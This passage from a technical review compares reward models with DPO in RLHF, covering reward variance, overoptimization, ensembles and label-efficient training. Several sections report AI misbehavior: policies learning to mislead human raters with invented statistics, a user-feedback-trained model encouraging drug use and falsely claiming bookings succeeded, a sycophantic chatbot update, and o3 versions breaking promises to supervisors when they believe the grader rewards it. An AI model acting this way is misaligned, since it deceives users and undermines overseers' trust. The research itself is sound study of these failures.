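$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

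Suppose a policy samples four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the baseline is 0.5. A second reward model gives the same responses 0.54, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.52. It ranks them identically, so it is just as accurate, but every update is a tenth of the size. Developers could fix this by multiplying the rewards by ten, but the problem is harder to fix when the reward model uses most of its range on outputs that the policy almost never writes and gives nearly equal scores to the rest.

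Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit grows as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the limit ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong can be fast if it gives a high enough reward to one good output.

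To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained several others on its labels. Some learned from stored outputs, some from outputs of the policy they would later train, and some from a mixture. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The table gives the reward models' properties for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, with all rewards put on the same scale.

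| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, the policy improved faster with a learned reward model than with the true reward, but in longer training a learned model stops helping sooner.

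After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on stored outputs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including the artificial one, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement.

The choice of test outputs also affects which reward model looks better. On stored outputs, the model trained on stored outputs is more accurate than the one trained on the policy's own outputs, 76.2% to 63.0%. On outputs the policy actually produces, the order is reversed. Reward models that were more accurate on stored outputs but less accurate on the policy's produced poor policies when used for training. Most of the accuracy figures for implicit rewards also come from stored outputs, so a 3-point lead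 there is weak evidence that the trained policy will be better.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, no single reward model produced the most improvement in all of them. The least accurate reward model on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match.

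Variance matters much less for methods that use only the order of the scores. In best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, the DPO rounds used a scorer only to pick the top and bottom outputs, so accuracy on the policy's outputs probably mattered most there.

A separate reward model may also help policy gradient methods by spacing its scores further apart. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that reward models scored the two outputs in a held-out chat comparison an average of 1.01 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.81 for implicit rewards. The team measured this on stored outputs and didn't train policies against the two scorers to see whether the wider spacing helped.

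## What the policy learns to exploit

A scorer that judges most outputs correctly can still train a bad policy, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely even when their high scores are mistakes. Removing the reward model changes which scoring mistakes the policy can exploit, but no arrangement eliminates them all.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Overoptimization is the stage of training when the predicted reward still rises but true quality falls. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these, used them for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

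With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The team measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

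The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gold score is 0.8. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so it reaches this peak at about $n = 147$. At $n = 60{,}000$, the KL divergence is 10 and the gold score has dropped to 0.53. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.16, the peak gold score rises to 1.0, at about $n = 1{,}400$.

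Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. At the same predicted reward, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of reward model, and only $\beta$ fell as size increased. More labels also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold score, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost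 the same distance.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n = 10$, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With $n = 100$, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the predicted reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The curves show how far small models depart from a larger one. They leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

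### Why high accuracy isn't enough

True quality falls when the reward model's errors favor the outputs that training makes more common. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error doesn't explain the fall. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then choosing outputs by predicted reward still raises true quality, but by half as much as predicted. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

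*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. The starting policy produces A and B with probability 49% each and C with probability 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If C scores 1 on that feature and A and B score 0, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows the best policy for these rewards as the KL penalty weakens.

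| Weight of the KL penalty | A | B | C | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

This reward model would be right on 92% of comparisons between different outputs from the starting policy, because nearly all of them are between A and B. It misjudges only one output, which raters almost never see. A low average error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training the policy changes which outputs it tends to produce.

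Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same weakness in real reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out summary comparisons, the accuracy of the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each reward model also scored the outputs it picked much higher than the others did, and reinforcement learning widened this disagreement. The labels were therefore not enough to determine which reward model was right about the top-scoring outputs, which matter most.

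### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it shows a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven strengths of KL penalty. SLiC stops widening the gap in probability between the two summaries in a pair once that gap is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

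With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak penalty, the policy often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to worsen almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well. The match therefore doesn't show that the cause is the same.

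The cause is probably different in DPO than in reinforcement learning, where the policy exploits outputs that the reward model overrates. Xu and colleagues' example showed that DPO can let probability drift to outputs missing from the data. To check that this wasn't peculiar to language models, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison.

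Developers also can't spot the peak from DPO's own training statistics. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate. Correcting for length, the best-known bias in such data, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

AI judges have this problem too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a rubric score as the reward. On the HealthBench-Hard benchmark, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimized rose to 72%.

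None of these studies compared a reward model with its alternatives using the same labels and the same measure of true quality. They show that overoptimization still happens without a reward model, but not which setup has the most of it.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Training can also teach a policy to exploit people's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

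A reward model stood between the raters and the policy on the question-answering task. The team trained one version on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They based this rule on their raters, who usually tried a couple of easy tests.

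| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

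Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. For the last column, the team used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from wrong answers becoming more convincing. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, but made more mistakes.

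The policy learned from a reward model or a pair of tests, but what it learned also misled people, who had never given it a reward. A reward that closely imitates people's judgments also reproduces their blind spots. The programming reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's (0.63).

Using the raters' verdicts as the reward would probably not have helped, since the raters already approved 30% to 47% of these wrong outputs before training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

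### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a reward model. They trained it directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for its own latest conversations, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs labeled good or bad. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

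Within a few rounds, the model learned to behave badly in ways that earned approval. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their tickets were booked, because admitting the error earned a thumbs-down.

In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from details of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Users reveal more about themselves than paid raters do. A policy usually has no information about its paid raters, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

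Other language models played the users, and some rewarded harmful answers because of their instructions. The experiment therefore shows how training on exploitable feedback changes the policy, but not how often real users give such feedback.

Williams and colleagues also tried two fixes. Adding safety data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but instead of lying to users, the booking assistant then learned to talk them out of booking, which is harder to detect.

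OpenAI had a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

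OpenAI doesn't say whether a reward model sat between the users' reactions and the policy. One probably did, because the company describes scoring responses that the policy writes during training, which no user would have seen. The case is therefore weak evidence about using human ratings directly, but better evidence that ratings from satisfied users can be a worse guide than the signal they partly displace.

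The same weakness affected the decision to release the update. In a live test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Which mistakes are worse

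The argument for direct human feedback is that a policy trained on it can exploit only the mistakes people make. A reward model adds its own mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A person reading those responses would soon have noticed that apologizing didn't answer the question.

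A reward model also gives the policy many more chances to find a mistake. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one output in 10,000. In a run like those in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the policy samples 2 million outputs, so it would produce about 200 that are badly overrated, and each time the update would make similar outputs more likely. A policy trained only on 5,000 human ratings would probably never come across one.

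That protection comes from having little feedback, so it disappears in a product that collects millions of reactions. Cursor collects feedback on that scale, and its programming agent found ways to avoid being scored. With enough users, a policy can also find the 2% who reward bad behavior.

A reward model's own mistakes are usually easier to catch than mistakes people share. Anyone who reads the tornado answer can see that it's wrong, and a developer who checks a few outputs can stop the run. Wen and colleagues point out that shared mistakes are more dangerous because the developers checking the outputs may be fooled too.

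A reward model learns from human raters, so it doesn't protect against their mistakes, and it adds errors of its own. Direct human feedback avoids these added errors, but they are mostly ones that developers can find and correct. How much direct feedback helps therefore depends on how well the available defenses work.

### KL penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty is the most common defense, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, limiting the damage without raising the peak gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that many penalties of this kind still allow reward hacking when training uses only stored data.

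Stopping early is still useful if developers know when to stop. They can't tell from the predicted reward, because it keeps rising after actual quality peaks, so they need an independent measure of quality, such as new human judgments.

An ensemble of reward models addresses the errors themselves. If five reward models make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them may not fool the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores. Suppose four models give a bad output 0.2 and the fifth gives it 1.7:

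- The average is 0.5, so the mistaken model still more than doubles the reward.
- The lowest score is 0.2, which ignores the mistake completely.
- The average minus a multiple of the variance is 0.32, if the multiple is 0.5. This penalizes outputs that the models disagree about.

If all five models overrate the output by the same amount, none of these methods helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But all the members still shared some biases. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Separate pretraining is also expensive, and most developers start from a single pretrained model.

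Disagreement between an ensemble's members is also an unreliable warning sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They thought this was partly because all its members came from the same language model.

### New labels and targeted repairs

Developers can also correct a reward model with new labels on the current policy's outputs, which is what Christiano and colleagues' Pong player lacked when it got stuck in endless rallies. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

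$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Two rounds add $0.69\,\beta d$, a third adds $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds. It does not change the shortfall from random noise, because that is part of the $\alpha$ term.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this kind of experiment for four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of its answers, and the team retrained a much smaller reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after four rounds in every version of the experiment. For most versions, the gains tapered off after three rounds, which fits the logarithm in the formula. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked much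 better than using only the latest ones.

The gold model in this experiment didn't reproduce the errors human raters make when they are tired or misled by a persuasive argument. New human labels can correct a reward model that overrates apologies, because raters notice the apologies, but not one that rewards invented statistics the raters believe.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, aim new labels at the outputs where the reward goes wrong. Their method starts from a reward formula that a person has written. For self-driving cars, for example, rewarding average speed sounds sensible but can lead the cars to block highway on-ramps. Instead of learning a new reward from scratch, the method adds a learned correction, $g$, to the original:

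$$\hat r = \hat r_{\text{original}} + g$$

In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behavior with that of a safe reference policy. If the original formula rewards something harmful, the reference policy wins those comparisons, which exposes the error. The loss for $g$ has three parts:

1. The usual Bradley-Terry loss makes the corrected reward fit all the comparisons.
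2. A penalty keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the original formula already ranked correctly.
3. On pairs it ranked wrongly, another penalty keeps $g$ near zero for the preferred behavior. The correction therefore has to lower the reward of the worse behavior instead of raising that of the better one.

The last part assumes that the original formula's errors are mostly overestimates, which are the errors a policy exploits. The second and third penalties fade over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong. On control tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

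The labels in these tests came from a simulated rater, and none of the tasks involved language models. In principle, developers could correct a learned reward model in the same way. But the method depends on a person recognizing that the reference policy did better, so it can't correct an error that people share.

### Policies that side with their grader

All these defenses assume that a policy exploits particular errors in the reward. A policy might instead learn a more general habit of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. In normal training, such a policy is hard to tell apart from one whose goal is to do the task well, because the grader usually rewards good work.

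*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this habit in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set of documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second set swapped these preferences. If a model follows the grader's preference in both cases, it is putting that preference ahead of what users or OpenAI's leadership want.

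Graders' and users' preferences had to conflict because models infer one from the other. A model that learns only that graders like double quotes might start using them because it infers that users like them too.

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more often on average. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that the models weren't simply getting better at absorbing the documents.

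The team then tried a conflict with more at stake. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

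In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

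Two of the four main coding tests showed a clear increase during o3's training, while the evidence from the other two was mixed. None of the other explanations the team checked, such as later versions reasoning for longer, accounted for the results, but the team couldn't rule out that something in the documents favored the grader.

These documents described an automatic code grader, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against a reward model creates the same habit or whether DPO avoids it. If training against a reward model does create the habit, repairing the reward model would change the policy's behavior in training, but the policy could still behave differently wherever it predicts that a different grader, or none, will score its output.

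## What a fixed number of human labels buys

The oldest argument for a reward model is that human labels are scarce. To test it, researchers have to give each method the same labels and see which produces the better policy.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives each method the same labels, base model, compute and tuning effort. Few studies match all four. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues gave both of their methods the same 800 rated translations, but their reward model also trained on other data.

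Computing is the hardest factor to equalize. With a reward model, much of it goes into generating unlabeled outputs. DPO could use the same amount only by training repeatedly on the same comparisons, which soon leads to overfitting. Comparing the total cost of labels and computing often makes more sense.

### DPO and PPO on the same comparisons

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, keeping everything equal except the amount of computing. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and tuned both methods in pilot experiments. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, which used a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning, coding, safety and following instructions.

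| Source of the comparisons | Number used | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange, votes on web posts | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF, human comparisons | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, synthetic | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The average lead is statistically significant but small. Another PPO run with the same UltraFeedback setup scored 61.7 instead of 62.2, so chance differences between runs can be nearly as large as the lead.

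The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. With DPO, the best of these five datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points, nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. A typical change of dataset would make less difference than that, but two of the five datasets left the DPO policy worse than it was before training.

The number of labels poorly predicted how much they improved the model. In a wider test of 14 datasets with DPO, training on 9,270 human-rated examples from HelpSteer gave an average score of 58.0, while training on 158,530 comparisons from HH-RLHF gave 58.1. HelpSteer's raters scored several qualities of each answer separately. Ivison and colleagues found that this worked better than asking for one overall judgment. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by changing what raters are asked than by changing the training method.

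PPO also used far more compute than DPO. Training the reward model took about 10 hours and training the policy took three days, while DPO took nine hours, possibly on fewer chips. Generating outputs took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. When the team generated outputs in larger batches, so that some were slightly out of date by the time the policy trained on them, training took 12 hours instead of 60. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

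### More prompts without more labels

Training the policy on new prompts without new labels soon brings little further benefit. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts with fixed reward models. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but scores on math and coding benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that using 20% or 50% of a set of newly collected prompts gave worse results than using 10%.

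These experiments varied the number of prompts, so they don't show that more labels are useless. When Hou and colleagues trained a reward model for mathematics on more data, it became better at picking the best of several solutions. It improved almost linearly with the number of questions, up to 11,000. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions.

But a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues also found. Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on about 260,000 comparisons from six datasets instead of 61,000 from UltraFeedback. Its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained against it fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

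### Collecting labels as the policy learns

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a much larger saving from changing when and how developers collect labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each prompt could yield one comparison. They tested four algorithms, all with a reward model:

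1. **Offline RLHF** collects all the comparisons from the starting model's outputs, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
2. **Periodic RLHF** stops after every 25,600 comparisons, trains a new reward model and policy on all the labels so far, and collects the next comparisons from the new policy's outputs.
3. **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
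4. **Information-directed exploration** does the same, but chooses which outputs to compare according to the reward model's uncertainty.

As in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, "offline" describes only the labels, so the comparison mainly tests the value of fresh labels.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also beat the offline version.

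For each of 64 prompts, the online algorithm samples 16 responses and sends two, chosen at random, for comparison. The policy then trains on that pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It also trains on two unlabeled pairs from each of another 64 prompts. About three quarters of the pairs that train the policy therefore have no human label, and the policy generates 32 responses for every label collected.

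### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoids the collapse but gives up some of the improvement. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number, $\epsilon$, to the training signal for each response:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

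Here $P$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that response $y$ beats response $y'$. If $P$ is 70%, the signal without $\epsilon$ is +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better response more than it lowers the worse one.

With the nudge, performance kept rising at the normal learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it works. In a basic policy gradient, the nudge would act like a change of baseline and leave the average update unchanged, so the benefit must come from noise in the updates or from ways this method differs from the basic one, such as training on the best and worst of 16 responses.

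### Choosing the most informative pair

To measure uncertainty, the fourth algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks, called heads, to the reward model. They share the main network, so they increase its size by less than 5%. Each head combines a trained network with a random one that never changes. The random parts make the heads disagree about unfamiliar responses, and training makes them agree where there are labels.

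Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the chance that the first response wins, and the algorithm sends raters the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The example below uses four heads instead of 100:

| Pair | Predictions of the four heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two answers the heads disagree about | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 50% | 0.125 |

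The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the second is worth labeling. Every head predicts about 50% for the first pair. The heads' predictions differ for the second, so a label there is evidence about which heads are right.

One example prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

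### Online learning without the reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried to update the policy online without a reward model. Their best version beat offline RLHF but did much worse than online RLHF with a reward model. Of these experiments, this second comparison comes closest to testing what a reward model adds when both methods can collect fresh labels.

In the first half of the result, a policy trained on fresh labels without a reward model did better than one trained with a reward model on old labels. The second half favors using a reward model. Online RLHF picks the pairs to label at random, so the advantage didn't come from choosing better pairs. It most likely came from the unlabeled pairs, which a policy without a reward model can't learn from unless it labels them with its own implicit reward.

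The paper doesn't name the loss used in this test, give the win rates in figures or explain whether the policy used its implicit reward on unlabeled pairs. The team also developed its algorithms by trial and error, and the paper doesn't say how much of that effort went into the version without a reward model. Asghari and colleagues deliberately left out the details needed to reproduce their results. The test is good evidence that a capable team found the reward model useful, but weaker evidence that nobody could get equally good results without one.

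### Simulated raters and a 1,000-fold projection

All the labels in these experiments came from a reward model instead of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model trained on real human feedback. The same reward model judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have scored well. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real raters' choices don't.

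Real raters would also slow the online method down, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means stopping about 310 times to wait for the raters.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between algorithms. According to these curves, information-directed exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The 1 billion figure extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 prompts in the experiment.

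Small errors in the fit would change the estimated saving a great deal. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of online labels. That power is about 2.2 if 20,000 online labels match 200,000 offline labels and 1 million online labels match 1 billion. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at 1 million online labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

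The measured tenfold saving still affects how to interpret the plateau that Hou and colleagues found. Asghari and colleagues cite that study as evidence that RLHF gains little from more preference data, but Hou and colleagues kept their reward models fixed while increasing the number of prompts. When the labels and the reward model are updated as the policy changes, the win rate continues to rise.

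Both results could also hold for the same policy. In Hou and colleagues' runs, the predicted reward kept rising after the benchmark scores flattened. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates judged by their simulated rater, so it is unknown whether their policies also kept improving on independent tests.

### Saving labels without a reward model

Researchers can also use DPO's implicit reward to choose which pairs to label, a method called active DPO. They disagree about which pairs are worth labeling.

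Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) propose labeling the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implicit reward in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. If the policy is confident and wrong, the label corrects a big mistake. With GPT-4 as the rater and models of about 800 million parameters, this method raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points for the same number of labels. On movie reviews, a version that also favored prompts with more varied outputs won 89% of comparisons after 512 labels. Random selection needed 768 labels to reach 88%, so this version used about a third fewer labels.

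By contrast, Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, ask for a label only when the gap is small, and otherwise train the policy on its own prediction. Their 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks with 32,000 labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 58.7 with 62,000.

Any method could have achieved most of that apparent 50% saving by stopping early, because ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after about 36,000 labels and the second half of the dataset added almost nothing. The extra 0.4 points also depended on the policy's own predictions. Without them, the method scored about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels.

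The third rule is from *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025). They calculate how a change in the policy's parameters would affect each pair's gap in implicit reward, then choose the pairs whose effects differ most from those of the pairs already labeled. With 50 labels per round, this rule earned more reward than random selection for three models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. They don't report how many labels it saved. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection on one of the three models.

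*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was less encouraging for active DPO. It compared a rule based on Muldrew and colleagues' with random selection on newer models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, the rule did not consistently improve win rates, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model from occasional collapses during training. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's outputs are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

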